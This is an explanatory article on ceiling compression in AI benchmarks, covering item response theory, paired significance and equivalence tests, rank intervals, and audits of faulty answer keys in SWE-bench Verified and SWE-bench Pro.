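# Score granularity and ceiling compression when comparing near-optimal AI systems

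## What a score can hide when systems are nearly perfect

AI developers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A system's score is usually the share it gets right, so there is a maximum. As systems improve, their scores approach that maximum and the differences between them shrink. Eventually, a reader cannot tell from the scores whether two systems are equally good or the test is too easy to show which is better. Psychologists and teachers encountered this problem long before AI researchers did, and they named it the ceiling effect.

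Suppose system A passes 99.0% of the items on a test and system B passes 99.9%. The scores differ by only 0.9 percentage points, but A fails ten times as often, on ten items in every thousand compared with one for B. The gap is also large in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A's odds are 99 to 1 and B's are 999 to 1, which gives log-odds of 4.60 and 6.91. The difference of 2.31 is the same as that between a system that passes half its items and one that passes 91%.

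An item here is one question, task or trial in a test. The answer key is the stored answer, set of software tests or expected end state that determines whether a system passes an item. Score granularity is how finely a scoring rule divides results, from one pass/fail bit to a continuous quantity such as running time. Ceiling compression is the shrinking of visible score differences between systems as they approach a test's maximum score.

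A test is saturated when its top systems score near its ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both conditions and use "stagnation" for cases where top systems cluster well below the ceiling. Using an index of how tightly the five best scores cluster, they found saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks. They add that saturation is not always bad, since on a valid test it can mean that the task is solved.

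Ghosh (2026), in *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth*, traces the compression of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Between 2020 and 2022, leading systems' scores ranged from 43.9% to about 70%. By 2024 and 2025, seven leading systems scored between 88.5% and 92.5%, four of them within 0.2 points of one another. Ghosh attributes this partly to averaging, because once every system passes most of the items, the remaining differences are in a few hard ones, and the mean dilutes them. If systems A and B both pass all 900 easy items, but A passes 90 of 100 hard ones and B passes 99, the nine-point gap on the hard items becomes 0.9 points in the total.

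### The ceiling effect in schools

*The History of Educational Measurement* (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025) dates the testing of candidates for Chinese government posts to more than 3,000 years ago, but traces the roots of the statistical theory of testing to work in England, Germany and France between 1860 and 1910.

The ceiling became a practical problem soon afterwards. In 1916 the psychologist Leta Hollingworth gave the Stanford-Binet intelligence scale to a boy aged eight years and four months, whom she called Child E. He passed everything meant for twelve-year-olds and earned credit at the adult levels. As Hansen (1992) recounts in *Discovering highly gifted students*, Hollingworth concluded that the scale's ceiling was too low and that his IQ score of 187 was surely an underestimate. She then gave him college-level tests.

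In 1971 Julian Stanley made the same remedy a national programme in the United States. Junior high school pupils who had hit the top of their own grade's test took the SAT, a college entrance exam that pupils normally sit several years later. Hansen reproduces results for pupils who had all scored in the 99th percentile for their grade. On SAT mathematics, 2% scored between 200 and 300, 40% between 410 and 500, and 1% between 710 and 800. Luck on the day explains some of that spread, but hardly a range that covers the whole scale. Stanley compared the grade-level test to a five-foot measuring stick, which cannot distinguish a child of five feet from one of nearly seven.

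Compression begins well before full marks. Evidence Based Education (2025), an organisation that works with schools on assessment, describes a pupil who scores 45 out of 50 in autumn and 48 at the end of the year, and asks whether the pupil improved a little or a lot. If all the questions are equally hard, the gain in log-odds is 0.98. A pupil who started in the middle of the scale, at 25, would have to reach about 36 to make the same gain.

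### What one item reveals about ability

That calculation borrows from item response theory, the branch of test theory that treats each answer as the joint result of a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty. Frank Baker's *Basics of Item Response Theory* (1985, revised 2001) credits the simplest version to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in the 1960s:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

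Here p is the chance that the system passes the item. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. Rearranging the formula gives ability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the log-odds of passing. The unit of this scale is the logit. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.72, but its effect on the pass rate varies widely. In Wright's (1977) table in *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model*, the first logit above an item's difficulty raises the pass rate from 50% to 73%, while the fifth raises it from 98% to 99%.

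The same curve determines how much we can learn about ability from a single result. If ability rises by a small amount d, the chance of passing, p, rises by about d × p(1 − p), because the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). The variance of a single pass/fail result is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in a result as the slope squared divided by the variance, which here equals p(1 − p). The information peaks at 0.25, when the system passes half the time. At a 99% pass rate it is 0.0099, about 1/25 of the peak.

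| Pass rate | Failures per 1,000 | Log-odds | Information per item | Items needed to match one passed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 91% | 90 | 2.31 | 0.082 | 3 |
| 99% | 10 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 250 |

The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information across items. With 100 items that a system passes half the time, the standard error is about 0.2 logits. If the system passes them 99% of the time, the error is about one logit, and reducing it to 0.2 would take about 2,500 such items.

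A perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Wright's procedure for estimating abilities by hand starts by deleting every item that everybody passes and every person who answers everything correctly. Two systems with perfect scores would both drop out at that step.

The model also simplifies by assuming that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally well and that an item harder for one is harder for all. Wright defends this as part of what "more able" means, because if one person does better on easy items and another on hard ones, the question of which is abler has no answer. AI systems may not fit these assumptions. For people, Wright advised looking for a distraction or a biased item whenever someone failed an item three logits below their ability, a failure that should happen about one time in twenty. Near the ceiling, nearly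 every failure is that unlikely, so a few errors in the answer key can account for much of the difference between two systems' scores.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models*, tested these ideas on AI systems that write formal mathematical proofs. They argue that plain pass rates hide real gaps, since an increase from 1% to 10% may mean more than one from 60% to 70%. Their procedure chose each system's next theorems by p(1 − p), weighted by how sharply a theorem had separated other systems, and it ranked ten systems using only 23% of the theorems. With only four systems to calibrate on, however, the usual statistical fitting produced estimates that bunched together, so they used a direct formula instead. AI tests rarely have anything close to the thousands of candidates who take school exams, so difficulty estimates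 for AI items deserve some suspicion.

### Four reasons for a tie

Two systems can get the same score because the scoring is too coarse, because the scale tops out too low to separate them, because noise exceeds the difference between them, or because they are equally good for the purpose at hand. Each of these causes calls for a different response.

Coarse scoring can hide differences between systems. Suppose two coding systems each solve all 200 tasks in a test, where a task counts as solved if the program returns the right output. One system's programs finish in a second, and the other's take a minute. Adding more tasks scored the same way would not break the tie, but timing the programs would.

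Two mathematics systems could answer every question in a school exam with flawless working, even if only one of them could also solve olympiad problems. An examiner may find no difference between their papers, however fine the marking scale, and only harder questions will separate the two systems.

A capped scale can hide differences between methods that the same test detects on weaker models. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of how best to describe a user's preferences to an AI agent, ran the same five comparisons on three models. The test distinguished the methods in all five comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B, three on the stronger GPT-4o, and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where several methods earned the maximum score on most tasks. *SimGuide* attributes the decline to the test. This is probably mostly right, though a stronger model may also need less help from a good description, so some of the differences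 may really have shrunk.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that systems with identical perfect scores can differ in ability. In it, researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups simulated a saturated test by keeping only items that the three best systems of the previous half-year had all passed, and only the attempts in which a newer system also passed. The scores therefore could not distinguish the systems. A language model then compared transcripts of the systems' work, two at a time, and the researchers used those comparisons to predict each newer system's ability on harder items. The squared error of these predictions was less than a fifth of that of a baseline that assigned every newer system the average ability of the earlier ones. The method is not yet dependable. In mathematics and science it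 failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-year periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Noise alone can produce a tie, even when the scoring rule plays no part. If systems A and B have true pass rates of 99.0% and 99.9% and both take a 100-item test, A will pass every item 37% of the time and B 90% of the time, so both will score 100% about a third of the time. A longer test would separate them.

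Sometimes it is right to treat two systems as tied. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two systems for transcribing appointment calls, one correct on 99.0% of calls and the other on 99.4%. If its staff read every booking back to the caller anyway, the clinic can buy the cheaper one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) makes this kind of judgement formally by setting a margin of five percentage points in people's ratings of open-ended answers, and finds all 28 pairs of its top-scoring models equivalent within that margin. Such a margin has to be based on the intended use. On a pass/fail test, a five-point margin would also treat systems that pass 94.9% and 99.9% as equivalent, even though the first fails about fifty times as often.

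Systems can also tie well below the maximum score. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) sorted benchmarks by type of task and found that the saturated mathematics tests had near-perfect top scores. Most writing tests also showed heavy clustering, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that a writing prompt leaves out things that decide what counts as good, such as the reader's taste. On this account, every task has a reliability ceiling, the fraction of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt can resolve, and no system can exceed it. The pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits measurement problems, since Akhtar and colleagues list noisy evaluation and insensitive tests among the causes of stagnation, and writing is hard to grade.

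### When the last 0.9 points matter

Log-odds are a good scale for ability, provided the model roughly holds, but often a poor one for deciding which system to use. The expected loss from failures is the number of uses times the failure rate times the loss per failure, so the benefit of switching systems depends on the difference in their failure rates, not in their log-odds. Moving from A to B prevents nine failures per thousand uses. So does moving from a system that passes 50.0% to one that passes 50.9%, although that gains only 0.04 in log-odds.

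Whether the difference between two near-perfect systems matters usually depends on how often the system runs and how much harm each failure does. If system A fails 1% of the time and system B fails 0.1% of the time, someone who runs a system a hundred times a year can expect one failure from A and most likely none from B. A company that runs it a million times a day can expect 10,000 daily failures from A and 1,000 from B. Even 10,000 may be tolerable if a failure only means that a customer clicks "retry", but 1,000 is far too many if each one sends a payment to the wrong account.

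Small differences in per-step accuracy compound over long tasks. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, every step must succeed, and nothing catches errors along the way. A, which succeeds on 99% of steps, finishes 37% of its jobs, while B, which succeeds on 99.9%, finishes 90%. In that setting, the difference of 0.9 points per step can determine whether a system is usable.

Log-odds can also exaggerate how much a difference matters in practice. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% adds another 2.3 logits, yet a person who uses either system a hundred times will almost certainly never see it fail. Near the top of the scale, one extra failure can also change the score a lot. If B fails one item in a thousand and then fails two on a rerun, its log-odds drop by 0.69, as much as in a fall from 67% to 50%.

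All of this arithmetic counts every failure equally. If A's ten failures in a thousand are misspelled names and B's single failure is a wrong drug dose, a hospital should prefer A.

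## Testing whether two top scores really differ

Before adding harder items or finer scoring, it is worth checking whether the existing scores differ by more than chance would explain. This takes five steps: putting an error bar on each score, putting one on the difference between the scores, comparing the systems item by item, adjusting for the number of comparisons, and reporting groups of tied systems where the results don't support a ranking. The running example is a 500-item test on which system A passes 480 items (96%) and system B passes 475 (95%).

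### Error bars on scores and differences

A score's standard error is the typical amount by which it would change if the test-makers drew a fresh set of equally suitable items. On a pass/fail test with n items and score s, it is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

which gives 0.88 percentage points for A and 0.97 for B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this number beside every score. To compare two scores that different laboratories published separately, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. For A and B the result is 1.31 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 2.6 points, so a lead of one point could easily be luck.

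This treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool, which suits most AI tests because they are meant to measure an ability that extends beyond their own items. Sometimes, though, the larger pool is irrelevant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the only noise that matters is how a system's answers vary from run to run.

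The formula gives a system that passes all 500 items a standard error of zero, as if its failure rate were known exactly. Yet a system that truly fails 0.6% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 500, so a perfect score only rules out failure rates above roughly 0.6%. *SimGuide* shows a milder version of this problem. For each comparison, it reported the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest thresholds because it had perfect scores on 35 of the 47 tasks, which left little variation to measure. Its low thresholds are therefore not a sign of good precision, and *SimGuide* advises readers to look at the count of perfect scores instead.

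Error bars are also too narrow when related items are treated as independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, a system that misunderstands a passage may get all of that passage's questions wrong. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's models that account for this grouping. They were about three times as large as the simple ones on DROP, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages. Prompt wording and the choice of judge add further variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

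### Comparing the systems item by item

The 2.6-point margin does not account for the fact that A and B answered the same items, and strong systems tend to fail the same hard ones. Items that both pass or both fail do not show which system is better, so a paired test uses only the items on which they disagree.

Suppose system A passes every item that system B passes, plus five more. If the systems were equally good, each of those five disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, as likely to favour B as A. The chance that all five tosses land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, and its result is called the p-value. The usual cut-off for calling a difference significant is 0.05, so five disagreements are too few to reach it, even when they all favour A.

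The same two scores can also arise from many more disagreements, which weakens the case for A:

| Items only A passes | Items only B passes | Exact p-value | Items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 780 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 | 1,720 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.36 | 2,970 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.55 | 7,060 |

The last column gives the required number of items, calculated as 7.85 × (d − g²) / g², where d is the share of items on which the systems disagree and g is the gap between their scores. It assumes that the systems would keep disagreeing at the same rates. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this standard formula to public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, a paired comparison needed less than half as many items as an unpaired one.

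The row with 12 and 7 is probably the most typical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For A and B, that corresponds to about 19 disagreements. Anyone with only the published scores can use this rule of thumb, but item-by-item results are better.

Many programs replace the coin-toss calculation with a bell-curve approximation. For the five one-sided disagreements, the approximation gives p = 0.025, a statistically significant win for A, while the exact test finds no significant difference. Kotawala found a real case on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion with 10,042 items. The models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart, and the p-value was 0.049 by approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. Neither p-value supports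 a strong conclusion. The approximation is least reliable when disagreements are scarce, as they are near the ceiling, so the exact test is the safer default there.

The exact test also cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all favor the same system. If a system fails five items or fewer, no rival can do significantly better in a single run, even with a perfect score. On a 100-item test, for example, 100% is not significantly better than 95%.

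### Running each system more than once

Repeated runs can overcome that limit because they show whether a system always fails an item or only occasionally. Wang separates the noise in a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of test items, and prediction noise, which comes from a system giving different answers to the same item. Averaging over runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise in paired comparisons on most tests, so averaging helps a good deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two systems scoring near 50% would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers that threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

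Sampling more answers per item has quickly diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per item halve the variance of a score, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it. The analyst also has to average each item's answers before computing error bars, because five runs of 500 items are not 2,500 independent items, and treating them that way makes the error bars too small. The coin-toss test doesn't apply to averaged scores, so the analyst instead takes the difference between the systems on each item and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n to get the standard error.

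Miller warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it also changes the system under test and can turn noise that averaging would have removed into noise that remains after averaging.

Hard tests are often small, and a test with fewer than 100 tasks has a lot of sampling error once systems pass some items and fail others, even when the items are very hard. Some people defend small tests by arguing that nobody passes a very hard item by luck. Wang accepts this argument for a single famous open problem, where one success is convincing because nobody expected it.

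### Many comparisons and tie groups

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two "significant" differences. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is never stricter and often finds more differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With either method, the analyst should decide which pairs to compare before looking at the results.

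The Bonferroni correction makes differences near the ceiling hard to detect. With 45 comparisons, its threshold is about 0.0011, and it takes at least 11 disagreements, all in the same direction, to get below it. A system that scores 98% or more on 500 items makes at most 10 errors, so this method cannot show that it is worse than another.

Kotawala used a stricter standard than statistical significance, calling a gap unresolved if the benchmark had too few items to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. Among 40 comparisons between small open models on four benchmarks, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. After a Bonferroni correction, 14 were unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 items, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

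When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of MMLU-Pro's items into 14 subjects, the count rose to six. It now included a pair of models 6.6 points apart, because their gap was concentrated in a few subjects and might have disappeared with a different choice of subjects. The correction matters to readers who use the test as a sample of academic knowledge, but those interested only in these 14 subjects can ignore it. The size of the correction is uncertain with only 14 groups, and Kotawala presents it as a sensitivity check.

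A leaderboard that lists ranks 1 to 10 doesn't show how uncertain those ranks are. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, replace each rank with a range. If, out of ten systems, one is significantly better than yours and three are significantly worse, your system ranks between 2 and 7. They apply Holm's method to each system's comparisons before counting. A popular alternative is the bootstrap, which randomly resamples the test items many times and records how often each system gets each rank. In their simulations, the bootstrap ranges covered the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Part of the reason is that truly tied systems share a range of ranks, and an interval must contain that entire range to count as correct. The bootstrap is therefore least reliable on leaderboards where many systems score closely,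 which is where rank ranges are most needed.

Another option is to sort the systems into tie groups. The first group contains the leader and every system down the list until one is significantly worse than the leader. That system then leads the next group. These groups are convenient, but their borders are partly arbitrary. If the leader A ties with B but significantly beats C, the border falls between B and C, even if B and C also tie.

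### Ties at the top of SWE-bench

In SWE-bench Verified, coding agents try to fix 500 real problems that users reported on the software-hosting site GitHub, and software tests check each fix. The benchmark's maintainers publish the result for every problem, so Liu, Liu and colleagues could carry out the whole procedure in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), using the public leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. The two leading entries had each solved 396 problems.

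None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The median pair disagreed on 61 problems, but their total scores differed by only one problem. With 61 disagreements, the exact test requires a net lead of 17 problems, or 3.4 percentage points, for significance, and the top thirty spanned only 8.8 points.

Comparing every entry with every other gave more separation. Of the 435 pairs, 194 were significantly different before correction and 41 after Holm's correction. Liu and colleagues then built tie groups by comparing each entry with its group's leader, and got three groups of 8, 12 and 10 entries. With the correction, they got two groups of 19 and 11. In the three-group version, the border between the first and second groups falls between entries with 382 and 378 solved problems, a neighbouring pair that the test could not separate.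 A buyer can reasonably prefer an entry from the first group to one from the third, but being on different sides of that first border is only weak evidence that two entries differ.

The same method found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the larger SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems and 24 entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%. So the method can find gaps when they are large enough for the number of items.

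The agents at the top of the Verified list mostly solve the same problems. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could affect a comparison among them. Among the leading entries, the stronger of two agents typically solved 93.5% of the problems that the weaker one solved, compared with about 77% expected by chance.

Deleting the problems that every system solves makes a test cheaper to run and spreads out the scores, but it adds no information. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty systems on only the 209 problems that some but not all of the top twenty solved. The spread of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the number of separable neighbouring pairs stayed at zero, because items on which two systems agree don't affect a paired test.

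Adding more problems of the same kind would help separate strong agents only slowly. For the ten leading pairs, leaving out two exact ties, the median number of problems needed was about 26,000. But if a pair disagreed on 54 of every 500 problems and the disagreements split 60 to 40, about 900 problems would be enough. It would therefore be more useful to add problems that strong agents solve at different rates. Scoring passing solutions more finely might also separate the agents.

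These results support the title's claim that coding agents "have converged" only in the sense that the agents overlap heavily. They do not show that the agents are equally good, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to separate two entries does not establish that they are equivalent. Even the two joint leaders each solved 18 problems that the other did not. The data also contain only one run per entry, from submissions made between 2023 and 2025. The analysis accepts every pass and fail as correct, although audits have found faulty tests in the benchmark.

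Single runs may understate the uncertainty considerably. In five cases, a team submitted the same model with the same scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work) on different dates. The scores within each case differed by a median of 27 problems, nearly twice the 14-problem range of the whole first tie group. Changes to the scaffolds between submissions probably explain some of that difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 problems depending on which of nine scaffolds ran it. A significant gap between two entries may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the underlying models.

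### How common saturation is

For most benchmarks, nobody publishes item-by-item results, so a survey of many benchmarks has to work from the scores alone. Akhtar and colleagues did this for 60 text-based benchmarks. They distinguish saturation from stagnation below the ceiling, where a new kind of system may spread the scores out again. Their index starts from the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of that gap:

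R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index S is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows beyond the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included many properties, age and test size had the most consistent associations with the saturation index. Larger tests were less saturated. Popularity made no difference after adjusting for age. The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options were about as saturated as the 31 that asked for free responses, and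 saturation was also similar in the 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which may be the most useful result for test designers.

The index does not account for how close scores are to the maximum, so it cannot distinguish saturation, where top scores are near the maximum, from stagnation, where they have stalled below it. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnating. The total of 29 therefore counts benchmarks whose top scores are close together, including some where scores could still rise substantially.

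The result on test size follows partly from how R and S are defined. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises R and lowers S even if the scores do not change. Larger tests can separate closer systems, but the regression is not independent evidence of this.

The choice of how to count items affects the index most. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n, so a 500-item test counts as having about 22. If the top five scores on such a test range from 94% to 96%, their method gives an index of 0.91, which is very high saturation. Counting all 500 items gives 0.12, which they would call low. For MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the five best scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, the index would drop from 0.92 to 0.14.

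They used √n instead of the full n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. They also ranked the benchmarks by the index both ways. The orders were similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. Using the top three systems instead of the top five also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

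This reply works for comparisons between benchmarks, such as older against newer ones, because those depend mainly on the benchmarks' order. It does not justify the figure of 29 out of 60, which depends on which side of a cut-off each benchmark falls on. The category names can also mislead in the other direction. In the example with scores from 96% to 94%, the full-n index of 0.12 counts as low saturation, yet the two-point gap is within its 95% margin of 2.7 points. By the ordinary significance test, two scores remain indistinguishable until S drops to about 0.02.

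The finding on private test sets rests on four benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true share among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%. An interval that wide is compatible with privacy preventing most saturation or making it worse. In conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "Myth Busting" as having no protective effect. Their data don't show an effect, but four benchmarks are too few to rule one out.

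### Showing that two systems are equally good

A significance test measures how strongly the data contradict the assumption that two systems are equal. A small or noisy test rarely produces strong evidence against that assumption, even when the systems differ. Treating a non-significant result as proof of equality would therefore make equality easier to prove with a worse test.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual starting assumption that two systems perform equally. The analyst first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the purpose at hand, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus the margin, the analyst rejects that assumption and treats the systems as equivalent for that purpose.

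If A passes 12 items that B fails, and B passes 7 that A fails, the 90% interval for A's lead runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. With an equivalence margin of three points, the systems are equivalent. With a margin of two, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence, and the report should say that the question is open. If A instead passes five items that B fails, and B passes none that A fails, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. The systems are then equivalent within two points, even though A may well be slightly better.

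*Response drift across frontier large language models* tested for both difference and equivalence. Forty-seven people rated ten models' answers to 62 open-ended questions by how far they deviated from an expert's reference answer. Eight of the models clustered between 77.6% and 80.5% deviation. High deviation is bad, so their shared "ceiling" is a cluster of poor ratings. An ordinary significance test found no difference among the eight (p = 0.27). Because this was not evidence of equality, the researchers added equivalence tests with a five-point margin. With a three-point margin, 24 of the 28 pairs still passed.

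The approach is right, but the justification for the five-point margin deserves scrutiny. *Response drift across frontier large language models* defends the margin by noting that it is far smaller than the 30-to-48-point gap between the eight models and the two best ones. That gap is a result of the same study, and it doesn't show how large a difference users would notice or care about.

The other problem is that the study reports using Welch's t-test, which treats the two models' ratings as unrelated samples. Based on the published confidence intervals, the standard error of the difference between Llama and Qwen would then be about 2.2 points, and their gap of 2.9 points would fail the five-point test. But the models answered the same questions, and their ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.90 on average across the eight models. A paired test that accounts for this has a standard error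 of about 0.8 points, and the pair passes comfortably. The conclusion therefore probably holds for the five-point margin, but the test named in the study does not support it.

*SimGuide* shows a good way to report a result when the data support neither a difference nor equivalence. Adding worked examples to a user's stated preferences raised GPT-4o's score by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was below the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect, so *SimGuide* reports the effect as unresolved rather than absent.

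Proving equivalence near the ceiling takes a lot of data because the margins that matter are small. Suppose a hospital can tolerate at most two extra failures per thousand uses, a margin of 0.2 percentage points. If two systems each pass 99% of items and their failures are unrelated, the test needs about 13,400 items for the 90% confidence interval of the difference to fit inside that margin, even if the two scores are identical.

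## Checking the answer key before trusting the last few points

A significance test treats every recorded pass and fail as correct. If the answer key contains mistakes, one system can outscore another just by matching those mistakes more often. The risk is greatest near the ceiling, where a strong system may fail more items because of mistakes in the key than because of its own errors.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the key is wrong on 30 of them. A system that answers every item correctly is marked right on only the other 970, so it scores 97.0%. This is the test's noise ceiling, the highest score a faultless system can get. System A errs on 1% of the 970 sound items and answers all 30 faulty ones correctly, but those 30 answers are marked wrong, so it scores 96.0%. System B errs on 2% of the sound items but gives the same wrong answer as the key on ten of the faulty ones. It scores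 96.1%, higher than System A, even though it makes more errors.

The general formula is

score = (1 − k)(1 − e) + k × m

where k is the share of items with a wrong key, e is the system's error rate on the sound items, and m is the share of faulty items on which it repeats the key's mistake. For B, this gives 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.961.

Even if B repeated none of the key's mistakes, the faulty items would hide most of its disadvantage. B makes twice as many errors as A, but its recorded failure rate would be 4.9%, compared with 4.0% for A. In log-odds, the gap would shrink from 0.70 to 0.23. Adding more items of the same quality would not help, because the error bars would narrow around the same biased scores.

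Readers can also use the formula to check a reported score. If the score is above the noise ceiling, either the auditors overestimated the number of faults or the system is passing items that a correct answer should fail.

### False failures and false passes

A false failure occurs when the grading rejects a correct answer. The stored answer may be wrong, the software tests may be too strict, or the prompt may leave out a requirement that the tests enforce. Sometimes the grader fails to recognise that the answer is correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number.

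A false pass is an accepted answer that doesn't show the ability being tested. The tests may be too weak to catch an incomplete solution, or the system may have memorised the answer in training or found it online. A wrong answer in the key can cause both false passes and false failures, because systems that make the same mistake pass and systems that answer correctly fail.

False failures that affect all systems equally lower the ceiling and compress the differences below it. When they affect systems unequally, they penalise whichever one gives correct answers in a form the test's author did not expect. False passes usually favour the weaker of two systems, because it gives more wrong answers that a lax test could accept. Memorisation favours whichever system saw more of the test in training, which may be the stronger or the weaker one.

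The two faults can also combine. If a test is so strict that an ordinary correct solution fails, a system that has memorized the author's solution can still pass.

### Two audited coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified came from an audit of the original SWE-bench. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

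They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that names the function differently will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

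The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions always failed on those 82 problems and the other 418 were sound, the noise ceiling would be about 84%, only three points above the best score.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentions that a later version of the software introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement of the previous six months. That count is also more than twice the 14-problem range of the first tie group that Liu and colleagues found on this benchmark.

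OpenAI checked how widespread memorisation was by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the human-written fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. This is good evidence that all three had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points each gained from this, so nobody can use it to correct the ranking.

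OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both counts may be low, since neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks.

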